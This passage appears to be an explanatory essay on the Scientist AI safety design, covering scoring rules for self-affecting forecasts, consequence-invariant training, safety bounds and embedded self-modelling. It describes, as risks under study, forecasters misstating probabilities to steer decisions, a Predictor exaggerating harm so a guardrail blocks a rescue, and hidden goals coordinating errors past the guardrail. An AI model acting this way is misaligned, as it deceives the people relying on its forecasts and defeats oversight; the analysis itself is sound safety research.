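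Developers who know how steep the response can be could reduce the error further by changing the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can make the error as small as the developers like. The stakes in their rule grow exponentially with the probability given to one of the two outcomes. In their illustration, a human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 2/3, but only a few cents when it is near 1/2. They prove that every rule with a similarly strong guarantee has stakes that vary this way. For questions with three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

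Even on yes-or-no questions, these rules don't remove the preference for extreme answers. Under the exponential rule, a self-consistent forecast scores higher the more probability it gives to whichever outcome the developers list first. If they list the bank's failure first, the best-scoring forecast is a 0.95 probability of failure, and the reward favours failure. If they list survival first, the reward favours survival, so the order of the two labels in the scoring code would influence whether the bank fails.

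To estimate how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses for questions with five outcomes and found the forecast with the best squared-error score for each. In the 948 cases that finished computing in time, the average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. A forecast that is seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another is off by about this much. The strength of the response was only modestly correlated with the error (0.31), and the location of the self-consistent answer mattered more. Because the responses were invented, these errors don't measure how inaccurate a forecaster of real banks would be.

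Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep these incentives away from the Predictor, but the scaffold's criteria need to be chosen with the same care. For the second bank, a rule that picks the forecast with the smallest gap would select 0.3, and a rule that picks the one with the lowest expected squared error would select 0.2. An auditor might easily mistake either rule for a plain preference for accuracy.

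### Asking about each possible response

The scaffold could also answer the outbreak question with two probabilities instead of one, 0.8 if people take no precautions and 0.2 if they do. Both figures stay correct whichever people choose.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, studies forecasts of this kind, in which someone asks what would follow from each available action and then picks one. The forecaster can no longer affect the outcome of a given action, but it can still influence which action the person takes. In an example Hudson borrows from Othman and Sandholm (2010), one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. An honest forecaster leads the person to the better action and scores −0.69 on average. If the forecaster claims the better action has only a 0.2 chance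 of success, the person takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can fix this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the person deciding always takes the action that looks best. Hudson solves this by using at least two forecasters and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the decision, because an outcome that is easier to predict helps every forecaster equally.

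Suppose two forecasters both tell the lie about the better action. Each one's score is reduced by the other's, so both get zero. If one of them switches to the honest 0.5, and the person goes by the more favourable forecast for each action, the person takes the better action. The honest forecaster then scores −0.69 before the subtraction and the other scores −0.92, which leaves them with about 0.22 and −0.22. So if each forecaster tries to maximise its own score, they won't both keep telling the lie.

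Hudson proves that under this rule the person takes the best action in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts about it. Forecasters have less incentive to be honest about the other actions, since nobody observes their results. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can give this guarantee. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but forecasters of real outbreaks would not know them.

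Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training reward forecasts for influencing the decision. With ordinary scoring, forecasts about the chosen action became more accurate, but forecasts across all the actions eventually became less accurate, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, the user's results kept improving.

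A second experiment started from models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Removing the reward for influence, which Hudson compares to training only on historical data, reduced the manipulation. Zero-sum scoring between two identical forecasts worked about as well, and scoring two different forecasts from the same model against each other worked faster. The first result modestly supports training a Scientist AI on a fixed dataset.

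Zero-sum scoring doesn't fit the Scientist AI design, because it scores forecasters on the results of decisions that their forecasts influenced. The design can still use the same form of question, because the Predictor can learn from old records what happens with and without precautions, and the scaffold can release both figures.

It is difficult to describe the responses precisely enough. Hudson's example is a professor who asks how lunch would turn out at each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order, so a forecast can still influence the choice of dish. Similarly, "people take precautions" could mean a week of wearing masks or a month of closed schools. If reading the figure of 0.2 persuaded people that masks would be enough, it could turn out to be wrong.

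## Training that gives no credit for consequences

Hudson's zero-sum scoring is meant to remove the incentive for forecasters to influence the outcomes they are scored on, whereas consequence-invariant training doesn't score the Predictor on outcomes. In Requirement 3.36, Bengio and colleagues state that nothing in the training objective, network updates or choice among saved versions may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what releasing its answers would cause.

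### Predicting an effect without being selected for it

The Predictor still has to learn what effects its answers would have. A training question can be how likely the bank is to fail if the scaffold publishes 0.95, and the correct answer is 0.95. A Predictor that outputs 0.70 is off by 0.25, and its penalty is the same whether the developers want the bank to survive or fail.

Developers can select for effects even when their motives are good. Suppose they have two versions of the Predictor that are equally accurate on the fixed dataset. One tends to put the chance of a bank failure two percentage points too high, and the other two points too low. The developers expect the second version to keep depositors calmer, so they choose it. Requirement 3.36 forbids this because the choice depends on the predicted effects of releasing the answers. They would have to toss a coin or compare the versions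 on some other fixed measure instead.

Penalising a Predictor for the harm it expects to cause also breaks the rule. It would teach the Predictor to underestimate harm, which would weaken the guardrail that relies on its estimates. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.30, and training penalises the squared error plus 0.2 times the Predictor's estimate. The Predictor then scores best by reporting 0.20.

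| Practice | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| Scoring answers about a release's effects against the posterior | Yes |
| Choosing among saved versions by their calibration on the fixed dataset | Yes |
| Blocking a release because the Predictor expects harm | Yes, because the scaffold does this outside training |
| Rewarding answers that users like | No |
| Choosing among saved versions by their errors after release | No |
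| Penalising a version because its answers would do harm | No |
| Adding the results of its own releases to the dataset during training | No, though a later training run may use them |

Fornasiere and colleagues state the rule more broadly, requiring every update to be the same no matter which consequences someone might want. They also exclude objectives that reward expected future performance, so developers couldn't train a Predictor to make its later questions easier. The system may still search a database or run code, but any trained component that chooses those searches should count as successful only if it brings the Predictor closer to the posterior.

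### Keeping forecasts from reshaping beliefs

Some training questions are about the future, where there is no record to check the answer against. The Predictor has to work these answers out from its beliefs about causes, and training might then adjust the beliefs to suit the forecasts. Bengio and colleagues offer a two-part objective as one way to prevent this:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

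Q_past is the Predictor's account of the dataset, D_n, including what caused the records and by what mechanisms. Q_future is the Predictor's forecasts, including the effects of releases. J_past scores the account against the dataset, and J_future scores the forecasts by how well they follow from the account. The *stop-gradient*, sg, lets J_future use the account's current values but not change them.

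For example, suppose the Predictor learns from records of past bank runs to assign a probability w of 0.30 to depositors panicking after a warning. Suppose also that the bank's chance of failing after a warning is 0.05 + 0.9w, which equals 0.32. The Predictor currently forecasts 0.50, leaving a gap of 0.18. Training could close the gap by lowering the forecast to 0.32 or by raising w to 0.50. Ordinary gradient descent does some of each. With a squared penalty on the gap and a step size of 0.1, one step lowers the forecast to 0.464 and raises w to 0.332. With the stop-gradient, the forecast still falls to 0.464, but w stays at 0.30 unless evidence from the records changes it.

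Bengio and colleagues haven't yet analysed whether this construction meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance. The answer also depends on how developers build the network. If the same weights produce both the account and the forecasts, a training step that lowers the forecast changes those weights and can shift w indirectly, even though the stop-gradient blocks the direct effect.

### Treating equally likely futures alike

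Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. The formal version of the rule turns this idea into a symmetry, requiring training to treat two futures alike if they are equally likely and the past gives no reason to distinguish them.

Suppose an election has ended in a tie, and a fair coin will decide whether A or B takes office. *Consequence shuffling*, as Bengio and colleagues call it, can swap each possible world with the one in which the coin lands the other way. The two worlds are identical before the toss and have the same prior probability. In general, a shuffle, written σ, must be reversible, leave all past variables unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every event.

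Applying σ to a Predictor gives a relabelled Predictor, σQ, which answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled question:

σQ(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

If Q gives A a 0.6 chance of taking office and B a 0.4 chance, σQ gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The definition then has three parts:

- A Predictor is consequence-invariant if no shuffle changes its answers. In this example, it has to give each candidate 0.5.
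- An objective is consequence-invariant if it always gives Q and σQ the same score.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if an update from Q to Q′ is always exactly as likely as an update from σQ to σQ′.

Requirement 5.4 applies this to the objective and the training process, but not to the Predictor. An untrained network will almost certainly favour A or B for no good reason, and a partly trained one will make uneven errors. Training is supposed to correct a bias towards A in the same way as a bias towards B.

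The exact posterior has the symmetry, as Bengio and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.3. Its answer to a shuffled question is

P_n(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D_n) / P₀(σx and D_n)

where P₀ is the prior. The dataset belongs to the past, so σ leaves it unchanged, and D_n is the same event as σD_n. The top and bottom of the fraction are therefore the prior probabilities of two shuffled events. Shuffling doesn't change prior probabilities, so the fraction equals P₀(y and x and D_n) / P₀(x and D_n), which is P_n(y | x).

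The target of training therefore does not favor one future over another that is equally likely. This symmetry can't replace accuracy, because a Predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is also symmetrical, and it is useless.

Most events that people care about don't have even odds. Without a forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.10, so a shuffle can't swap failure with survival. The formal model handles this by tracing chance events to random noise. Suppose the bank fails if a hidden random number from 1 to 10 is 1. A shuffle can swap 1 and 2, which turns "the bank fails" into "the number is 2", an equally likely and harmless event. An objective that rewarded bank failures would treat the two events differently and so break the rule.

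But the condition on a Predictor's answers applies only when its set of queries includes both the original question and the shuffled one, and a question about a hidden random number has no ordinary wording. The protection is therefore stronger when people can describe more of the shuffled events. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

### Steering a number along a line

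The earlier example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step illustrated the scaffold's power to choose among self-consistent answers. It also shows what kind of steering the symmetry excludes. At each step, the system releases a probability q for an upward move, and a random draw between 0 and 1 decides the move. The example assumes that any released q from 0.25 to 0.75 becomes the actual probability of an upward move. It treats lower values as 0.25 and higher values as 0.75.

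The July 2026 version of the paper appears to have an inequality the wrong way round. As printed, the number moves up if the draw is at least q. Releasing 0.7 would then give an upward move a 0.3 chance, because a draw is at least 0.7 only 30% of the time, and only a release of 0.5 would match the actual chance. If the number instead moves up when the draw is below q, releasing 0.7 gives a 0.7 chance, as the accompanying text requires. The symmetry argument works in both cases.

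The number starts at 0. The shuffle replaces each draw with 1 minus the draw and each release q with 1 − q, so every path becomes its mirror image. A path that would have reached +3 reaches −3 instead. For any position z, a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(up at z) = 1 − Q(up at −z)

If the Predictor forecasts 0.7 at +3, it has to forecast 0.3 at −3 and 0.5 at 0. A Predictor that steered the number to +10 would push it upwards from both +3 and −3, which would break this symmetry.

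| What the system releases | Same as its mirror image? | Where the number goes |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | Yes | It wanders around 0 |
| Always 0.75 | No | Up by about 50 in 100 steps |
| 0.75 below +10 and 0.25 above it | No | Close to +10 |
| 0.75 below 0 and 0.25 above it | Yes, with 0.5 at 0 | It stays close to 0 |
| 0.75 above 0 and 0.25 below it | Yes, with 0.5 at 0 | Far up or far down, with equal chances |

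The symmetry does not protect against the Predictor that pulls the number back to 0. With this Predictor, the number would be within 2 of its starting point after 100 steps about 96% of the time, compared with 24% if the system always released 0.5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection does not cover a target at the point of symmetry. In a more realistic case, such a target might be keeping things as they are.

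Pushing outwards on both sides is also symmetrical. It makes each move easier to predict, lowering the average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.19, and it eventually sends the number to an extreme. The Predictor can't choose which extreme, but that helps little if both are disasters. The training target excludes such a Predictor, because the exact posterior gives 0.5 at every position if all releases are equally likely under the prior.

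That result depends on the prior over releases. Suppose the prior put all its probability on the system always releasing 0.75. The posterior for an upward move would then be 0.75 at every step, the forecast would come true, and the number would climb steadily. The mirror-image shuffle would no longer preserve the prior, so this posterior would still count as consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies must be sensitive to the prior. So whoever sets the prior over the system's own releases could determine in advance which self-fulfilling answer the posterior favours.

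A second version of the example has more symmetry, which rules out more of the ways the Predictor could steer the number. The number now moves around a circle, like an hour hand that jumps one hour at a time, and a random spin after deployment sets its starting position. No hour is special, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to make the same forecast at every hour. It could push the hand clockwise forever but couldn't make it stop at three. If the mirror symmetry also held, the Predictor couldn't push the hand clockwise either and would have to forecast 0.5 at every hour.

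### From the formal rule to a real network

Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards particular consequences breaks the formal symmetry, at least in standard cases. For example, one Predictor might always forecast 0.6 for an upward move and another might always forecast 0.4, so that both are 0.1 away from the posterior. If the system released their answers for 100 steps, the first would move the number up by about 20 and the second would move it down by about the same amount. An objective that gave credit for upward movement would favour the first, but a consequence-invariant objective has to score the two equally because they are mirror images.

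Nobody has shown the reverse, that a training process that follows the informal rule also has the formal symmetry. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship to future work, but they say the symmetry would follow from another of their requirements, that a question and its shuffled version are equally likely to come up in training.

This seems plausible for the objective but less so for the updates. When a neural network learns about one sentence, its answers to others with similar wording also change. A shuffle might pair a short, common sentence with a long, convoluted one, and a training step is unlikely to affect both in the same way. A real network would therefore probably satisfy the definition only approximately. Bengio and colleagues allow that they may eventually want a relaxed version.

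The symmetry is also hard to test from a Predictor's behaviour. To show a violation, a tester must find two futures that are equally likely under the prior and that the past doesn't distinguish, then show that the Predictor treats them differently. Coin tosses supply such pairs, but bank runs rarely do, because a future where the bank fails differs in many other ways from one where it survives. Auditors could check the informal rule more easily, by reading the training code and the records of how developers chose among saved versions.

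### What old records leave undecided

Developers who follow the rule perfectly still need to know how the finished Predictor will choose its answers when people are reading them. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of a prediction when choosing it, and *consequence-aware* if it takes them into account. Both terms describe the trained system, unlike consequence-invariance, which is a property of the training.

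A Scientist AI must be able to predict that publishing 0.95 would ruin the bank, because the guardrail's question is about that outcome. It only has to avoid adjusting its answer based on what the scaffold will do with that answer.

Rubi and Johannes mainly consider an oracle trained on historical data that its own predictions did not affect. Several kinds of oracle would do equally well on such data. One kind estimates each probability and reports it. Another considers every possible report, predicts the consequences of each, and gives the one with the best expected score. When nobody reads the reports and the scoring rule is proper, the report with the best expected score is the estimated probability, so both oracles give the same answers.

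The two oracles can disagree once people read their answers. In the earlier bank example, the chance of failure is 0.225 + 0.25q after a forecast of q. The score-seeking oracle would publish 0.2 under squared error, although 0.3 is the only forecast that would match the resulting chance of failure. More historical data wouldn't have revealed the difference, because the two oracles agree on all of it.

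The same records fit oracles with longer-term aims. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy over all future questions would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would benefit if people stopped asking questions. Rubi and Johannes also describe an oracle that tries to make its earlier forecasts come true when it later gets the chance.

The guardrail in a Scientist AI could give the Predictor a later chance to make an earlier forecast come true. Suppose the Predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, and someone then proposes announcing a rescue. The Predictor could exaggerate the harm the announcement would do so that the scaffold blocks it, and the bank would fail as forecast. This is harder because the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, but the scaffold may include earlier queries in the context.

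Rubi and Johannes thought an oracle that takes no account of any of its effects was unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no way to make training favour one. Hubinger and colleagues had a similar doubt about language models trained on historical data.

Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting has an advantage in simplicity, because an oracle has to estimate the probabilities whether or not it reports them honestly, and searching for the best-scoring report takes extra computation that gains nothing in training. They also think it plausible that training will produce a *myopic* oracle, which considers only the current prediction. In the comments, one of them thought this more likely than not, but added that no gradient pushes towards myopia and no current method can test for it.

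The training objective that Bengio and colleagues propose has only one minimum, where the Predictor correctly answers every query in a vast family that includes old records, the future and the effects of releases. A Predictor that distorted its answers about the future or the effects of releases would have a higher loss, so in theory the objective can distinguish it from an honest one. Bengio and colleagues describe this as turning the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment into one of finding the minimum. But real training covers only a sample of queries and stops short of the minimum, so it remains unclear whether the remaining errors are honest mistakes or distortions.

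### A goal that nobody rewarded

LawZero concludes that because the training doesn't reward consequences, it doesn't produce a schemer. *AI Safety*, a September 2026 article that Bengio co-wrote, concludes that the design removes incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence. An obvious objection is that a network can acquire a goal that nobody rewarded, which is known as the inner alignment problem. Bengio and colleagues address this objection, but independent researchers don't yet seem to have published a detailed critique of the formal rule.

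To explain human behaviour, for example, a network has to represent plans and goals, and it might do so with a general planning procedure. If this procedure came to pursue an aim of its own but still answered the training questions correctly, the aim wouldn't affect the score, so training would neither reward nor remove it.

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that training starts from a random network, which is too incoherent to have a persistent goal, and moves towards a target that has no goals. The danger therefore lies in the networks between these two, which include every network that people will actually use.

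Bengio and colleagues reply that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training gives no signal that would lead to them. To help cause a serious harm, a Predictor would have to get past the guardrail many times by underestimating risk in ways that fit together. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and seriously harming 100 users might require 100 mistaken approvals for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors with a given loss made each particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

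The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. But the tiny number comes entirely from treating them as independent. Suppose a single quirk, such as underrating risks that build up slowly, caused all 10,000 mistakes, and 1% of the networks had it. Then 1% of Predictors would be dangerous. A hidden goal could have the same effect, because it could coordinate every mistake.

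An appendix to the paper gives a geometric version of the rarity argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each query. Predictors with the same loss have arrows of the same length. If there are a million dimensions and 100 of them matter for some harm, a randomly directed arrow has on average 0.0001 of its squared length in those 100. Suppose a Predictor is dangerous only if its share is at least ten times that average. The chance that a randomly directed arrow meets this condition is below 10^−304, according to the appendix's formula.

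This calculation assumes that the errors point in random directions, which is another form of the independence assumption. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection weakens if harmful errors line up with directions in which networks can vary a lot without changing their loss. Whether they do has to be tested on trained networks, since it can't be derived from the geometry.

The Explainer also makes a hidden goal harder to pursue, because it requires the Predictor to support its answers with intermediate statements. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance that a release causes panic at 0.4, and the chance that the bank fails at 0.9 if people panic and 0.05 if they don't. The overall chance of failure is then 0.39. To report 0.05, the Predictor would have to falsify one of those three numbers, for instance by giving panic a probability of zero. Training would penalise that answer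 for conflicting with the Predictor's answers to other questions about panic. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might also contain beliefs it can't express in words, which the Explainer couldn't reveal.

### How the bound works

The safety theorem, Theorem 5.26, groups Predictors by their training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. At every step of training,

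chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If no more than one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound holds because the dangerous share of each group after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall chance is an average of these shares.

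This proof doesn't use consequence-invariance, so the theorem would also hold for a system trained by rewarding results, although C_bad might then be enormous. Consequence-invariance supports the claim that C_bad is small, because it removes the most obvious way that training could select for dangerous Predictors.

Training could still produce dangerous Predictors by accident. Suppose one in a million Predictors with a certain loss is dangerous, but one in a thousand is dangerous among those whose loss barely changes when their weights change slightly. If gradient descent tends to settle on Predictors of that kind, it could make a dangerous one up to 1,000 times more likely, even though it uses no information about consequences. Bengio and colleagues expect such accidental links between what training favors and what is dangerous to be weak, but they haven't proved it.

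R_shell is just as hard to determine, because for the groups that matter most it describes untrained networks that happen to perform as well as trained ones, which are far too rare to find by random sampling. The safety case also assumes that the prior and dataset are neutral, and that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total added harm within A_safe.

A weaker result in the paper holds even if C_bad isn't small. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system's added harm approaches what it would be under the posterior. This result applies only in the limit of unlimited training, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous Predictor when developers stop training.

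Researchers could test both quantities, at least in part. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Researchers could also look for accidental links by checking whether features of training, such as gradient size, predict which Predictors with the same loss are dangerous. If they do, training could be favoring dangerous Predictors even though it doesn't reward the harm they cause.

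## Whether a world model can leave itself out

In the 2026 formal argument, the Predictor forecasts the effects of its own answers. A year earlier, Bengio and colleagues described a Scientist AI as having "no built-in situational awareness", which seems to contradict this. Some critics doubt that an AI that can't model itself could predict a world that contains it. Whether the two descriptions conflict depends on what the system is supposed to leave out.

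### Outputs, workings, identity and memory

A world model might have no variable for the system's outputs. It could then represent a bank, its accounts and its depositors, but not the fact that a Scientist AI published a probability of 0.9 for that bank.

A world model might represent the AI's outputs but not the system that produces them. Most depositors similarly know that a forecast came out but know nothing about the network, the dataset or the scaffold's rules.

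A model could also fully describe its own outputs and machinery without linking that description to the computation now running. Similarly, a man with amnesia could read his own biography and learn the facts in it without realizing it is about him.

Memory is a separate matter. A system could know a great deal about itself and still keep no record of earlier queries.

| What might be missing | The 2025 paper | The 2026 paper |
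|---|---|---|
| A variable for the outputs | Users can ask about a world without them | Included for every query |
| A description of the workings | Left outside the imagined world when the AI designs experiments | Allowed, like any other true-or-false statement |
| Knowledge that the described system is itself | Not built in | Not needed to answer questions about releases |
| Memory between queries | None | None |

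Bengio and colleagues (2025) use *situational awareness* to mean a system's grasp of its own place in the world, which they trace to a combination of senses, a lasting internal state and short-term memory. They describe the Scientist AI as having no "built-in" situational awareness, which means only that its designers don't supply it. They concede that a hidden agent inside the network might still work out its situation from the wording of a question.

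By 2026, the world model included the Predictor's own outputs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor is part of the world it models and that this causes difficulties. But the Predictor doesn't have to identify a release as its own to forecast the effects. The query specifies the release and its value, and the Predictor predicts what would follow, as it would for a ratings agency's forecast.

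Only the lack of memory carries over unchanged, and it needs a careful test. According to the 2025 paper, two identical queries should get the same answer. In the 2026 design, the Predictor may average over intermediate statements that the Explainer samples at random, so answers to identical queries could differ slightly even without memory. Testers would have to check whether earlier queries shift the average. A scaffold can also supply memory by putting earlier questions and answers into the context. Bengio and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that this kind of feedback, combined with new observations, could turn the system into an agent.

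### The case for including the system

A Scientist AI's training data may make it hard to leave the system out of its own world model. The system would learn from much the same records as today's chatbots, including LawZero's papers, interviews with Bengio and, in any training run after launch, news reports about its forecasts. Contextualization records most of these as things people said, but the simplest explanation for so many people discussing such a system is that it exists.

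Developers could delete every record that mentions the world model. This would fit badly with Requirement 3.16 of the formal argument, which requires a growing dataset to reveal as much about the world's causal structure as observations can. Deletion might not work for long either. If depositors at hundreds of banks withdrew their money within the same hour, an Explainer proposing causes might well suggest that they had all read the same forecast.

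The argument also assumes that the system affects much of what it has to predict. This is plausible for banks, elections and outbreaks if many people use the system. But the system doesn't affect the weather in Montreal, the structure of a protein or anything that happened before its launch, so the world model can leave it out when answering those questions without losing accuracy.

Finally, the argument assumes that a model can't predict an effect accurately while ignoring its cause. Suppose that after launch the scaffold publishes a forecast of 0.9 for half of a group of banks and nothing for the others, for reasons unrelated to their finances. In the bank example, the first half fail with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.10. A model with no variable for forecasts can't distinguish the two halves, so its best forecast is 0.525 for every bank, which is 0.425 away from the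 true probability each time. Its average squared error is about 0.25, compared with 0.07 for a model that includes the forecasts.

This is a good argument for including a variable for the outputs, but it doesn't show that the system must recognise itself. The depositors react to a number from a source they trust, and the Predictor can represent that source in the third person, as "the Scientist AI that LawZero runs". The calculation gives the same result whether or not anything in the network marks that system as the one doing the calculating.

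Self-recognition could help a Predictor with one task, predicting what the system will release, because the Predictor could use its own unfinished calculation as evidence. But when the scaffold queries the Predictor about what would follow from releasing 0.9, the query already fixes the release, so the Predictor doesn't have to predict it.

This reply covers only the releases that the query sets. If the system publishes a forecast every month and a user asks whether the bank will survive the year, setting January's forecast leaves the other eleven unspecified. With 256 options each month, those eleven have about 3 × 10^26 possible sequences, too many to specify an answer for each. The Predictor has to estimate which sequences are likely, so it needs some model of how the scaffold chooses. Under this design, the Predictor can therefore avoid predicting itself for one release at a time, but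 not over a long period of use.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk given between the two papers, Bengio (2025) compared an ideal predictor to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens. The comparison holds for goals, but a simulator that applied those laws to the whole world would also have to simulate the computer it was running on. Bengio also said in the talk that the model has to anticipate what will happen after a particular deployment of the predictor, so the model has to include the predictor's outputs.

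### A machine that does the opposite

Even a system with unlimited data and computing power can't publish a correct forecast about everything. For example, a lamp's controller could read the system's published probability that the lamp will be on at noon, then leave the lamp off if that probability is 0.5 or more and switch it on if it is lower.

A definite forecast is always wrong, because publishing 1 keeps the lamp off and publishing 0 turns it on. The smallest possible error is 0.5, which comes from publishing 0.5 and so keeping the lamp off. This is the most extreme form of the outbreak example, with certainty in place of 0.8 and 0.2. A regulator who rescued every bank with a high published chance of failure would create a less extreme case.

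Forecasting a probability solves the problem only if the controller's response is gradual or random. If the controller switched the lamp on with probability 1 − q after reading a forecast of q, a forecast of 0.5 would be right. Randomising the forecast can also help. Suppose the scaffold published "on" or "off" on the toss of a fair coin. The controller would do the opposite, so the published word would always be wrong, but someone who knew the procedure and not the result of the toss could correctly put the chance that the lamp is on at 0.5.

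If the Predictor treats the release as set from outside, it has a correct answer for each case. The probability that the lamp is on is 0 if the scaffold releases 0.9 and 1 if it releases 0.1. If the controller leaves the lamp off when it sees no forecast, the probability after a refusal is 0. All three answers are correct because the controller never reads them. The logical limit applies only to what the system can tell the controller. The Predictor can still work out what the controller will do, and the scaffold can deal with such a machine by refusing to answer.

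The problem would return if a controller could read the Predictor's unpublished estimates, for instance by running a copy of the Predictor. The controller could look up the estimate for the case the scaffold had actually chosen and do the opposite. Setting the release from outside wouldn't help, because the controller would be reacting to the calculation rather than the release.

### Agents outside their worlds and inside them

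Theorists first met this difficulty in agents, which choose actions to reach goals. The best-known idealised agent is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose each action, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program 10 bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. A Scientist AI would similarly favour short programs but would have no reward to maximise.

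*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents like AIXI *dualistic* because they act on their environment from outside it. It compares AIXI to Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only on a screen, affects it only through a controller and never has to think about himself. The other character, Emmy, is inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same parts as everything else in it and is too small to hold a complete model of it.

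AIXI can't represent a world that contains AIXI, because each of its hypotheses is a computable program and no program can compute what AIXI does. A trained Predictor, however, is an ordinary program, so a theory of the world can include it.

Emmy's size problem does affect the Predictor. A network with a trillion weights couldn't store them all as facts about itself and still have room for everything else it has learned. It would need a rougher description, such as "a system that publishes well-calibrated forecasts". That might be enough to predict depositors' behavior, but it would leave out the system's mistakes. A guardrail that relied on it could underestimate the harm those mistakes might do over many releases.

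The other difficulty that carries over is reasoning about options the system knows it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 brings more. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5.

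The agent goes wrong by proving the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If it could prove this, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some sentence would make that sentence true, it can prove the sentence. So the agent finds the proof and takes the smaller sum.

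Ordinary probability has a milder version of the same problem. If the Predictor were certain that the scaffold would release 0.05 for the bank, then "the scaffold releases 0.95" would have probability zero. The bank's chance of failure given that release would then be undefined, as it is for any query that contradicts the data. The do-operator avoids this because it sets the release to 0.95 whatever the Predictor expected. But it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a wrong answer can go undetected if it keeps the scaffold from ever publishing the forecast that would expose it.

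### Programs that predict themselves consistently

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) showed that idealised programs can predict one another, and themselves, without contradiction. Its oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query, not an AI that answers people's questions. A program can query whether program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

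This freedom to answer at random lets the oracle handle contrary programs. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answered yes more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no every time. If it answered yes less than half the time, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Both cases are contradictory, so the oracle must answer yes exactly half the time. Unlike the lamp's controller, the program receives only a random yes or no, not the probability itself.

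Fallenstein and colleagues used such an oracle to build agents that live in the worlds they reason about. Each agent evaluates an action by working out what would happen if its own output signal were 0 or 1. This is much the same as setting a release from outside. When several of these agents interact, they play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which none could do better by changing its strategy alone.

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and there is a consistent oracle for each. For example, if each depositor wants to withdraw only when the others do, one oracle would lead to nobody withdrawing and another to a run that ruins the bank. Consistent self-prediction is therefore possible in theory, but consistency doesn't determine which self-fulfilling outcome to bring about, and a Scientist AI's scaffold also has to select one.

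These oracles are also far from practical. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a *limit-computable* version, which a program can approximate with a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though it generally can't tell when they have settled. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts limit-computability as an advantage of reflective AIXI, a variant of Hutter's agent that uses such an oracle. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would reason about improving itself.

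*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) takes self-modelling further. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, a condition called a *grain of truth*, the agent's predictions converge on the right probabilities, even when other agents are learning at the same time. This is hard to achieve because each agent's hypotheses must include other agents that are forming beliefs about that agent. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet the condition while still covering every computable universe.

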